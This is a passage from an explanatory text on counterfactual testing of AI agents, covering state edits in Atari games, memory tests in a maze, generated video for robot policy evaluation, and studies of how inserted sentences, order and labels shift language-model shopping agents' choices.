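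The state also determines what counts as success. Witty and colleagues filled in one segment of the Amidar board, which the player would otherwise have had to cover. Because they edited the state and not just the image, the game counted the segment as done. The agent therefore started at least as close to finishing the level as before, yet its reward fell about tenfold.

Sometimes the tester wants a mismatch between the picture and the world. Hiding an object that still affects the simulated world tests whether the agent needs to see it. *CG-World* lists this as a separate type of branch, in which only the observation changes.

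An edit to the state can still reach the agent in a form that the tester didn't expect. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recoloured objects in Breakout. An agent trained with PPO, a common training method, scored 391 in the ordinary game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The agent received small greyscale images, in which a new colour is only a new brightness. A tester should therefore check how well the red ball stands out in those images before concluding that the agent depends heavily on the colour of moving objects.

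### A push in the corridor

Some dependences show up only if the change comes in the middle of a run. To find out whether an agent was storing information in its own memory or in the world, Déletang and colleagues built a small T-shaped maze with a wide corridor. A grass tile at the start meant the reward was at the left end of the crossbar, and a sand tile meant it was at the right. The agent could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was out of sight well before it had to turn.

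One of the two trained agents had an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from step to step. The other had no memory, so its action depended only on what it could see at that moment. Yet both nearly always found the reward. After grass, the agent with memory went left with probability 0.996 and the one without it with probability 0.990. After sand, they went right with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.977, respectively.

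The memoryless agent managed this by walking along the wall on the side of the reward. At the end of the corridor, it could tell which way to turn from the wall beside it, without remembering the cue. The agent with an LSTM took the same route, keeping to the correct side at least 98 per cent of the time, so nobody could have told the two apart by watching.

Déletang and colleagues let each agent see the cue and walk three steps, then moved the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs per case.

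| Cue and push | Correct end, agent with memory | Correct end, agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent with memory went back and collected the reward, while the other followed its new wall to the wrong end. (A value of 0.996 may well be a perfect record, because the estimation method starts from even odds and never quite reaches 1.) The test doesn't show what the LSTM had stored, which could have been the grass or simply "left". But the information must have been inside the agent, since the push had removed it from the world.

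This test required changing the world without changing the agent's memory. If the experimenters had reset the LSTM agent's memory at the moment of the push, the agent would have had no reason to go back.

### Freezing the opponent in Pong

The suspicion about Pong comes from a real discovery. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose their moves with a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that a person can read. One of their Pong agents decided where to move by comparing the heights of the two paddles, and largely ignored the ball.

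The tree could do this because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames during 100,000 frames of random play, and found a correlation of 0.996. They also suggested a reason to use the paddle instead of the ball. The ball flickers on screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable sign of the ball's position.

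The saliency maps of ordinary neural-network agents gave no such hint. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player watching the whole game. So Delfosse and colleagues tested the agents in two changed versions of Pong. In one, the opponent was invisible but still playing, and both the neural networks and the decision trees fell to the level of random play. In the other, the opponent stopped moving once it had returned the ball.

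Freezing the opponent's paddle is a better test than making it invisible. The agent never saw a screen with a missing paddle in training, so its play might collapse for that reason alone. When the paddle is frozen, every object is still there and looks as it always did, but the paddle's height no longer indicates where the ball is going.

The original game's code is closed, so this version had to be made without it. The *HackAtari* paper explains how. The Atari console stores a game's state in 128 numbered memory cells, and researchers have worked out what many of them hold. In the road-crossing game Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle appears in both cell 21 and cell 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites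 the new value at the next step.

The program that freezes the opponent compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is heading for the agent, the program keeps writing the height at which the opponent last hit the ball into cell 21. Once the agent has returned the ball, the program lets the opponent play normally. Blüml and colleagues' later version reads the ball's horizontal speed directly from memory and freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

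A game of Pong goes to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In the *HackAtari* experiments, agents trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. Random play scored −20.1, so the agents were still returning some balls. When Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents against the frozen opponent, these averaged 18.1. The changed game is therefore no harder to learn, and the first agents failed because of what they had learned in the original. (People who tried the changed version did not get worse at it either.)

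Blüml and colleagues reran the test with agents from six training methods, most of them published by other researchers. The scores are averages over the middle half of the games, ranked by score, which reduces the influence of extreme results.

| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
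| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The scores of five of the six agents collapsed. IMPALA's score hardly changed, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. IMPALA was far from the best player in the ordinary game, but it seems to have learned to follow the ball. It differed from the other agents in both its training method and its network, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

These scores don't quite prove that the networks use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball, because a paddle that stands still while the ball flies is also unfamiliar and might confuse an agent in some other way. The readable tree makes the substitute explanation much more likely. So does a further experiment, in which Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of their decision-tree agents and retrained them. The retrained agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the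 same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. To settle the question for a particular network, a tester would need the single-frame test described earlier.

Memory editing works on the original game, so testers can use it on agents that other people have already trained. But it can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, a tester can stop the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program. JAXtari rewrites the games, so a tester can change the ladders, gravity or the rewards before the program builds the game, or alter the state after each step. However, Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences between simulators prevent a policy trained in one from working directly in the other. A tester with an agent trained on the original Pong must therefore train a new one to use the rewrite, and the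 new agent may not learn the same habits. This training is quick, since JAXtari agents can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card.

### Edits that fail or contradict themselves

Cell 50 is a derived variable, one that the game calculates from others. Writing to it has no lasting effect, so a tester could mistake a failed change for a finding about the agent. The same mistake is possible with the enemies in Amidar. They apparently follow a timetable that lists a position for every moment, so an enemy that the tester moves will, as Tosch and colleagues put it, "teleport" to the next place on the list. If the agent doesn't react, the tester might conclude that it ignores enemies, when the enemy had left its new position after a single frame. To move the enemy permanently, the tester has to replace the timetable.

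The opposite mistake is to change a variable without updating the variables derived from it. Suppose a game stores the ball's position and the height at which the ball will reach the paddle. If the tester moves the ball but doesn't update the height, an opponent that uses the height will move to the wrong place. Checking the state and the screen a few frames after the edit catches most errors of both kinds.

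Past images cause a subtler problem. One image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents usually receive the last four images together. They also act only on every fourth frame, which makes the oldest of those images 12 frames old. If the tester moves the opponent's paddle by 40 pixels and redraws only the current screen, the other three images still show it in its old place. What the agent receives is a paddle that leapt 40 pixels in one step, and if its action changes, it may be responding to the leap. (The frozen opponent mostly avoids this, because a paddle that stops doesn't leap.)

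The cleanest remedy is to redraw the older images too, with the paddle moved by the same amount in each, but this requires the saved states behind them. Without those states, the tester can hold the paddle at its new height until the old images have dropped out, giving both copies the same actions so that they stay in step. The ball will have moved by then, so this tests a slightly later moment than the tester chose.

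Waiting doesn't help if the agent has a recurrent memory, like the LSTM in the maze, because it can keep old information for much longer than four steps. If a robot has seen a mug on the left for fifty steps and still reaches left after the tester moves the mug to the right, it may be relying on its memory. The tester would be wrong to conclude that mugs don't affect its actions. The same choice about memory arises in simulations of whole societies. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), each simulated person enters a branch with the memory it had in the original run, which is right if the question is how someone with that past would respond to a change.

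If the question is about the mug itself, the tester can rerun the episode from the beginning with the mug on the right, so that the robot's memory forms in the changed world. The robot may then move differently from the first step and never reach the moment under test. Forcing it to repeat its recorded movements prevents that, but gives it a past containing actions it might not have chosen. Wiping the memory is simpler, but puts the robot in a condition it never meets halfway through a task. Each method has side effects, so it makes sense to try more than one. If the robot reaches right when its memory formed with the mug on the right, but left when the mug was moved there only at the last moment, then its action depends on where it remembers the mug being.

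## Producing changed scenes with image and video models

To test whether a robot's actions depend on a mug in a real kitchen, someone has to move the mug by hand instead of changing a value in computer memory. They also have to leave everything else exactly where it was, and repeat this for every run. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs of a robot policy. With recorded driving, the tester can't move anything, because only the footage is left.

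Building a simulated copy of the kitchen is slow. Someone has to model every object, soft things like towels are hard to simulate, and making the result look like the robot's camera images can take months. The alternative is to edit the camera images with a generative model, a network trained on many pictures or videos to produce new ones.

A tester can use such a model in two ways. To test a claim stated in advance, the tester can change the scene, such as by adding a red cloth to the table, and see whether the agent's action changes. A tester who has no hypothesis yet can pick a different action, such as going left, and have a computer search for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it.

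### Searching for the smallest change

Searching directly among the pixels doesn't work well. Changes too faint for a person to see can flip a network's action, but they don't show whether the action depends on enemies or ships. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing pixel-based method on Atari games, and the new picture was either identical to the old one or full of "snow". They therefore built a network that limits the search to pictures resembling the game.

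They started with a trained agent and split its network in two. The first part, A, turns the last four frames into a list of 256 numbers, z. The second part, π, turns z into a probability for each action. Anything on the screen that affects the agent's action has to do so through z. Olson and colleagues then let the agent play for 25 million steps and used the recording to train four further components:

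1. An encoder, E, compresses the current screen, s, into 16 numbers.
2. A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The 16 numbers therefore keep what is irrelevant to the action, such as scenery, and lose what is relevant.
3. A generator redraws the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers lack whatever informed the action, the generator has to work that out from the probabilities.
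4. A Wasserstein autoencoder, consisting of an encoder E_W and a decoder D_W, compresses z into 128 numbers, z_w. It arranges them so that a small step from one realistic internal state of the agent usually leads to another.

Without the discriminator, the generator can redraw the screen from the encoder's numbers alone, so it doesn't use the action probabilities, and changing them doesn't affect the picture.

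To find out what would make the agent choose action a′, the search starts from the current z_w and adjusts it step by step to minimise

‖z_w − E_W(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′)).

The first term grows as z_w moves away from its starting point, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The resulting z_w gives new action probabilities. The generator produces the changed screen from these probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

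In the game Q*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid and colours its squares, the agent was about to move up and to the right. In the changed screen, that square was already coloured, and the agent chose to move up and to the left instead. In the changed Seaquest screen, an enemy appeared on the left and the submarine turned round to shoot.

These pictures illustrate a change inside the agent. The search alters z_w, and no step in it guarantees that the agent would choose a′ if it received the finished picture. A tester should therefore feed the picture back to the agent and check. (This takes some care, because the agent needs four frames and the generator draws one.)

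To test how realistic the pictures were, Olson and colleagues had 30 non-experts in machine learning play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate 30 screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, those from the full network 4.00, and those from a stripped-down network 1.93. The paper reports that the difference between real screens and the full network's was not statistically significant. But that difference is nearly a point on a six-point scale, which is not small, and a non-significant result from 30 raters is weak evidence that the two are equally realistic.

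A second study tested whether the pictures could help people identify a faulty agent. Olson and colleagues trained an agent with its own ship masked from the screen, so its input never showed the ship's position. It scored about as well as a normal agent. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which was faulty, then studied ten changed screens per agent and guessed again. One group of 30 saw generated screens. For the other 30, each changed screen was the most similar real screen, out of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

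| Screens shown | Correct after the videos | Correct after the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Nearest real screen | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With the generated screens, 60 per cent also identified the fault, compared with 17 per cent for the real ones and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The generated screens revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The ship's position had no influence on the agent's action, so changing the action didn't require moving the ship. Even 25 million real screens often contained no close match, so aliens appeared and disappeared for reasons unrelated to the agent.

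The comparison between the two agents wasn't quite even, because Olson and colleagues doubled the discriminator's usual weight for the faulty one to make the changes more visible. This could have made the faulty agent's pictures look different from the normal agent's, but it wouldn't explain why so many people picked out the ship.

The generator also made mistakes. It once drew two submarines in Seaquest, though two never appeared together in its training data, and shots in Space Invaders sometimes vanished. When a shot is missing, a tester can't tell whether the shot mattered to the agent or the generator failed to draw it. The ball in Pong would be at similar risk because it is also small.

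*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) simplified the task by treating it as translation between kinds of image. It groups screens by the action the agent takes, such as moving left or moving right, and trains a network to turn screens from one group into screens from another, much as earlier networks turned horses into zebras without changing the background. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described research on counterfactual explanations for such agents as relatively limited. The large image generators that have appeared since Olson's study take written instructions, so they are better suited to the opposite approach, in which the tester chooses the change.

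### Deleting road users from recorded drives

A natural change to a driving scene is to delete a road user who shouldn't matter, such as a car parked well behind. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) reports that many models that forecast road users' movements are overly sensitive to causally irrelevant objects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier project, CausalAgents, which tests such models by deleting the irrelevant road users.

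*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) applies the idea to SparseDrive, a system that plans a car's path. SparseDrive detects road users in images from six cameras and represents each one as a separate list of numbers. Its planning part then attends to the 50 detections with the highest confidence and outputs six points for the car to drive through. The audit uses 81 moments from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It removes one road user's numbers, runs the planning part again and measures how far the path moves.

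A separate calculation scores each road user's physical relevance. The score is near zero for someone off to the side or behind, and high for someone ahead in the car's path or closing in on the car. If a road user with a score near zero shifts the planned path, the planner may be relying on something spurious. The audit compares the average influence of relevant and irrelevant road users. It also removes all the irrelevant ones together, which can catch a dependence that single removals miss.

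This method doesn't edit the images, so it can't leave a smudge where a car used to be. But it tests only what the planner does after detecting the road users. It also uses physics to define relevance, so it might count a child on the pavement as irrelevant because the child is in nobody's path yet, even though a careful driver might slow down.

The reverse test deletes something that ought to matter. Some driving models write out their reasoning before they give a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases the object that the reasoning names as relevant, then runs the model again on the edited camera images. Comparing the new reasoning and path with the originals can reveal, for example, a model that no longer mentions the erased pedestrian but still brakes. To judge how large the change in the path is, the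 study compares it with the change caused by blanking the camera images entirely.

However, the model also receives a record of the car's recent movement, which this test leaves unchanged. If the car was already slowing for the pedestrian, the record still shows it slowing after the pedestrian is removed. A model that continues whatever the car was doing will keep braking, like the policy that copied the brake light. To separate the two explanations, a tester could pick a moment before the car had begun to slow.

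The direction of a change in the plan matters as well as its size. *Beyond the Leaderboard* intervenes on pedestrians, which should affect the plan, and on lighting, which it treats as a nuisance. It records whether the plan became more or less cautious, which a lower benchmark score wouldn't show.

All these tests concern a single decision. If the new plan is to brake where the original driver carried on, the next recorded frame no longer matches the car's position. Following the consequences further requires a way to generate the frames the car would have seen.

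### Running a robot inside generated video

A world model can do this because it predicts what an agent would observe next, given its actions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) to test policies for ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot. The policies take camera images and a written instruction, and output one second of movement at a time. The world model was based on Veo 2, a diffusion model that produces video by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could predict what the cameras would record, given starting images and a sequence of robot poses.

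The team began with ordinary scenes, comparing eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The generated videos ranked the policies accurately, although they showed lower success rates than the real robot achieved. Changed scenes took more steps:

1. Photograph an ordinary scene with the overhead camera.
2. Describe the change in words to an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and rewrite the robot's instruction if necessary.
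3. Use another specially trained version of Veo 2 to generate matching views for the other three cameras, one at the side and one on each wrist.
4. Give the images and the instruction to the policy, pass its movements to the world model, return the new images to the policy, and continue for eight seconds.
5. Judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.
6. Rebuild the edited scene on a real table and run the policy there.

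The last step makes the study useful because it shows how far to trust the other five. The team tested four kinds of change this way.

| Kind of change | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Background | Added a red, green or blue cloth |
| Small distractor | Added an unfamiliar soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size |
| Large distractor | Added an unfamiliar soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size |
| Object | Added an unfamiliar object, such as a teacup, and told the robot to handle it |

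The team tested five checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, under these changes. For the checkpoint that did best in ordinary scenes, the videos predicted that the toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The ranking on the real table was almost the same. The team measured agreement with the mean maximum rank violation, which finds, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the videos ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages those differences. The result was 0.06, so the videos misordered only conditions with similar real success rates. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it covers only four kinds of change on a single policy, and so few points can line up fairly well by chance.

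The team also compared all five checkpoints under each kind of change. Predicted and real success again correlated strongly, especially for the cloths and toys. Every checkpoint did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to rank. As in the ordinary scenes, the best policy's predicted success rates under the four changes were lower than the real ones.

The cloth and toy changes are the informative ones for a tester looking for spurious reliance, because the task stays the same. The object change alters both the scene and the instruction, so the success rate alone can't show which of the two caused the failures. The videos can help. In one, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the policy reached for a banana instead. In many of its failures in this condition, the arm similarly moved towards a more familiar object.

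Comparing edited scenes with ordinary ones has another flaw. In the ordinary scenes, all four starting images came from real cameras, but in the edited ones the model generated three of them. Part of any drop in predicted success could therefore come from the generated views rather than the cloth. A tester could measure this effect by generating the same three views for an unedited scene.

A tester who only wants to check the policy's first decision can skip the world model. The policy outputs its first second of movement from the edited starting images alone, so the tester can compare that movement with and without the cloth and avoid any errors in the video the world model would generate. This comparison won't show whether the robot eventually succeeds.

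Generated video also allows tests that would be reckless on a real robot. When the policy was told to grab a red block quickly and a person's hand was nearby, the arm touched the hand. When it was told to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, it closed the laptop on the scissors. The team reproduced both behaviours with props.

### When the video is wrong

An edit can change things the tester meant to leave alone, which is called a fat-hand intervention. With world models, the unwanted change can also come partway through the run. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. If the policy then does something odd, the tester can't conclude that the intended edit caused it.

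A world model can also ignore the policy's actions. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of feeding actions into the same video model and measured how closely the robot arm in the video followed its reference path. The model scored 0.158 without any action input and hardly better, 0.162, when it received the actions through cross-attention, a common way to feed extra information into a network. Converting the actions into a map aligned with the image, and supplying this alongside the video, raised the score to 0.353. A model that ignores actions would still show the arm heading for the bowl even if a red cloth made the policy swerve away.

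Ordinary measures of video quality can hide this. Ma and colleagues took 324,000 short generated segments from a competition with more than 100 teams and chained them into complete runs. Annotators scored each run from 0 to 3, with the top two marks reserved for runs that had the same outcome as the real one. A measure of how stable the background looked had a correlation of −0.45 with this score. A motionless video has a wonderfully stable background and ignores every action. The measure that best matched the annotators' scores, at 0.88, was whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame. (Part of that agreement is built in, since the annotators also gave marks for visual quality.)

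Errors accumulate too, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. The pixel accuracy of SVD, a general-purpose video model, fell from 14.1 decibels at the start of a 40-second run to 6.9 in the last eight seconds. Giving another model a memory that always includes the first frame raised its accuracy over the same period from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels. The Veo runs lasted only eight seconds, so they provide little evidence about longer tasks.

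The most awkward error for testing is a failed grasp that the video shows as a success. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them tends to show the object rising with the gripper. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) point to another cause. Earlier models generated only one camera's view, which often doesn't show whether the fingers have closed around the object, and the object would snap into the gripper without being touched. Ctrl-World also generates the wrist camera's view, which greatly reduced the problem. Its training data included about 19,000 failed runs as well as 76,000 successful ones.

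Ma and colleagues found that the competition models often overestimated success. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real robot's success rates on tasks such as putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9 per cent refers to an average of six video measures, not to these success rates, and compares GigaWorld-1 with the best general-purpose model. The gain over Cosmos-Predict2.5, the strongest rival overall, was 11.6 per cent.

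In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false successes directly. They altered the end point of recorded arm movements so that some grasps would miss, and had their world model generate videos of the results. Nobody knew exactly what would have happened, but a person can see that an object shouldn't rise when the gripper has missed it. Li and colleagues collected human judgements of such defects, trained a second network to predict them, and used its scores to train the world model further. In 160 test videos, the share with implausible handling of objects fell from 48.1 to 6.3 per cent. For GE-Sim 2.0, an existing model, the share was 7.5 per cent, or two more videos.

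A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, so Li and colleagues also compared the world models' predictions with a physics simulator. Four policies each attempted three two-armed tasks in an easy and a hard setting, with ten runs for each of the 24 combinations, or 240 runs in total. The world models received the starting images and recorded actions, and annotators judged from the generated videos whether each run had succeeded. Ctrl-World's success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, and DreamTrue's by 7.08. Misjudging one run in ten changes the success rate by ten points, so DreamTrue's average error was less than one run per condition.

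DreamTrue's predictions were also only 0.42 points too high overall, compared with 5.42 for Ctrl-World. But DreamTrue's error was small partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It showed 12 failed runs as successes and 11 successful runs as failures.

Mistakes in both directions shrink the effect that a counterfactual test is meant to measure. Suppose a red cloth lowers a policy's real success rate from 80 to 40 per cent. Ctrl-World showed success in 26 of the 144 real runs that had failed, and failure in 13 of the 96 that had succeeded. If it made these mistakes equally often with and without the cloth, its videos would show success rates of 72.8 per cent without the cloth and 45.4 per cent with it, a drop of about 27 points instead of 40. With DreamTrue's error rates, the drop would be 32 points. The real distortion could be worse, because an edited scene is less like the training videos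 and the model may make more mistakes on it.

These error rates come from replaying recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to a generated image. In a test like the Veo study, policies do react to generated images, so one strange frame can lead to a different movement and then to stranger frames.

Video therefore works best for choosing which scenes to rebuild on a real table. These need to include some scenes in which the robot succeeded on video, as well as scenes in which it failed, because the world model can show a success where the real robot would fail.

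## Changing what a language-model agent sees

A language-model agent's world is mostly text: web pages, files, the output of programs it has run, and its instructions. Text is much easier to edit than video. A tester who replaces "$20" with "$25" knows exactly what has changed, and doesn't need a world model to predict what the rest of the page would look like.

The agent's memory is also easier to handle. Each time a language model chooses an action, it relies only on what it learned in training and on one long text, called the context, which holds its instructions, the pages it has opened, and its earlier notes and actions. A tester who saves the context has therefore saved the agent's memory in a form that people can read and rewrite, which they can't do with the memory of a robot that has been looking at a mug for fifty steps.

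### Intercept, change, rerun

Testers usually put a small program between the agent and its environment. The program receives every page, file or tool output first and changes the chosen element before passing the text on. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, write this as õ = I(o), where o is the real page, I is the tester's edit and õ is what the agent receives.

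The program edits the page but not the shop behind it, so the two may not match, like the painted paddle and the real one in Pong. An agent that sees a price of $25 on the product page may find $20 in the basket. The program has to make the same edit wherever the price appears, or the run has to end before the agent can notice the difference. Cherep and colleagues ended their runs as soon as the agent put something in the basket. The agent's own notes can also conflict with the edit. If the agent wrote down "$20" before the edit, its context now contains two prices, and the tester has to correct the note or start the run from a point before the agent saw the price.

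The tester then runs both versions many times and compares how often the agent makes each choice, because someone who uses a company's model over the internet usually can't make it reuse the same random numbers. If an agent picks product A in 60 per cent of runs, two runs on the same page will give different results 48 per cent of the time, so a different result from a single run on the changed page is almost no evidence that the change mattered.

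### One sentence under the title

Cherep and colleagues used their program, ABxLab, to find out what influences a shopping agent's choices. The agent had two product pages from a mock online shop open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the basket. It received the code of each page without pictures, wrote down its reasoning before each step, and could take at most ten steps.

In a third of the set-ups, ABxLab left both pages unchanged. In the rest, it added one of ten sentences below the title of the first or the second product. Some of these sentences appealed to experts or to popularity ("This product is a best seller!"), some created urgency, some mentioned a drawback, such as that the product couldn't be returned, and some made an offer, such as free shipping. Ten sentences, 50 pairs of products and three conditions gave 1,500 set-ups. With 17 models and several variants,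 the study included more than 80,000 trials.

The products in each pair had to be similar, because an added sentence won't make an agent choose a product that is obviously worse. Both products came from the same category, with prices within 50 per cent of each other and ratings within 10 points out of 100. Cherep and colleagues also removed products whose titles already contained phrases like "top-rated". They then chose a second set of 50 pairs with equal ratings, and finally used ABxLab to rewrite the prices in that set so they were equal too.

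The table gives some of the results in percentage points. A value of 20 means the feature made the agent 20 points more likely to choose the product.

| Chooser | Viewed first, original pairs | Cheaper, original pairs | Cheaper, equal ratings | Added sentence, original pairs | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.4 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
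| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

The last row comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each on the original pairs. Their choices shifted by 4 to 10 points, and only the effect of the added sentence was statistically significant. Some of the agents' shifts were 90 points or more.

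That contrast is a little unfair, because the 93.2 for Llama 4 Maverick comes from pairs with equal ratings, which the people never saw. On the pairs that both people and agents saw, the largest price effect for any agent was 34.3 points, and nine of the 17 agents responded less to the added sentence than people did. The agents were still more sensitive overall. Averaged over order, rating, price and the added sentence, people shifted by about 7 points and the least sensitive model by about 13. For some agents, ratings mattered most: o4 Mini was 81.2 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product, compared with 5 points for people.

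GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product it viewed first. Price, rating and the added sentence had almost no effect, so a tester who varied only those would have wrongly concluded that the model's choices were stable.

A cheap product often differs from an expensive one in other ways, such as its brand or how the seller describes it, and an agent could be choosing by those differences instead of the price. Cherep and colleagues tested this by rewriting the prices so that both product pages showed the same one, then checking whether agents still preferred the product that used to be cheaper. None of the 17 agents did to a significant degree, so they had been going by the displayed price.

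With ratings and prices equal, 13 of the 17 agents still cared which product they had viewed first, and 12 of those preferred the second. Order is the clearest case of a feature that shouldn't matter. The added sentences are less clear, because a real recommendation from Wirecutter, a product-review site, is some evidence of quality, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a better deal. (Those two had the largest effects.)

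Cherep and colleagues think that the agents follow a sort of hierarchy, choosing by ratings first, then by price, and by other things only when ratings and price are tied. Their evidence is that the effects grew as the products became more alike. The cleanest comparison for the added sentence is between the equal-rating pairs before and after the price edit, since the products were the same. The sentence's effect on o3 rose from 18.7 to 48.4 points between the two. But a simpler explanation is possible, based on the mathematics of a second shopping study.

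### Shuffling the whole shelf

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) changed nearly everything at once. Their mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to choose something that would suit a typical person, then picks one product. The listings came from Amazon, with eight in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines.

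For each category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, put the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" on random products, and randomly raised or lowered prices, ratings and review counts. We can't tell from a single choice why the agent made it. But because positions are random, the products in the top left corner are no better on average than the others. If an agent picks products in that corner more often than others over thousands of pages, the position must be the cause.

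To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model, which economists use to study choices among several options. It gives every product a score V by adding up a contribution from each feature. For GPT-4.1, the fitted score was

V = position + label − 1.612 ln(price) + 8.300 × rating + 0.739 ln(reviews) + θ.

Here θ is a constant for each product, which covers whatever the experiment left alone, such as the brand and the picture. "Overall Pick" adds 0.802, "Sponsored" takes off 0.248, and the scarcity label has no significant effect. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

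P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈)].

(The full model also adds random noise to each score, and this formula follows from the assumed shape of the noise.)

To see how much position alone matters, imagine eight identical products. Everything in the score except position then cancels. For GPT-4.1, the top row is worth 1.045, the first column 1.122, the second 0.019 and the third −0.013, while the bottom row and the fourth column count as zero. The product at top left scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and exp(2.167) is 8.73. The product at bottom right scores 0, and exp(0) is 1. Over all eight places, these values add up to 23.36. The agent should therefore choose the top left product 8.73/23.36 = 37.4 per cent of the time and the bottom right one 1/23.36 = 4.3 per cent of the time. The whole grid looks like this:

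| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Bottom row | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

An agent that ignored position would choose each place 12.5 per cent of the time. The other two models in the study also chose the top row more often, but favoured different columns. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second place in the top row most often, 27 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, 20 per cent of the time. No single place would therefore give a seller the best chance of being chosen by all the models.

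The coefficients can also be used to compare features. For GPT-4.1, moving up a row adds 1.045 to a product's score, and a price rise of 91 per cent subtracts the same amount. So a product in the top row could cost nearly twice as much as an identical one directly below it and be chosen equally often. If a product is chosen 10 per cent of the time, an "Overall Pick" label would raise that to 19.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower it slightly for all three models.

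Randomising everything lets a tester estimate every effect from the same few thousand choices, but the analysis assumes that the effects add up. If the "Sponsored" label put an agent off only in the bottom row, the estimates would show a mild dislike of the label in every row, unless the tester included a separate term for the combination of label and row.

The formula also offers the simpler explanation of o3's result. With only two products, one that leads by a score of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Suppose an added sentence adds 1 to a product's score. If the two products were tied, the sentence raises that product's chance of being chosen from 50 to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 points. If the product was already ahead by 3, the same sentence raises its chance from 95 to 98 per cent. Making the prices equal brings more pairs close to a tie, so the effect in percentage points grows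 even if the agent gives the sentence the same weight as before. The growth alone therefore doesn't establish a hierarchy, though one may exist.

Allouah and colleagues also ran simpler tests in which the products were identical except that one had a lower price or a slightly higher rating, so there was only one sensible choice. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4o chose a different product 71.7 per cent of the time. Larger differences led to fewer errors.

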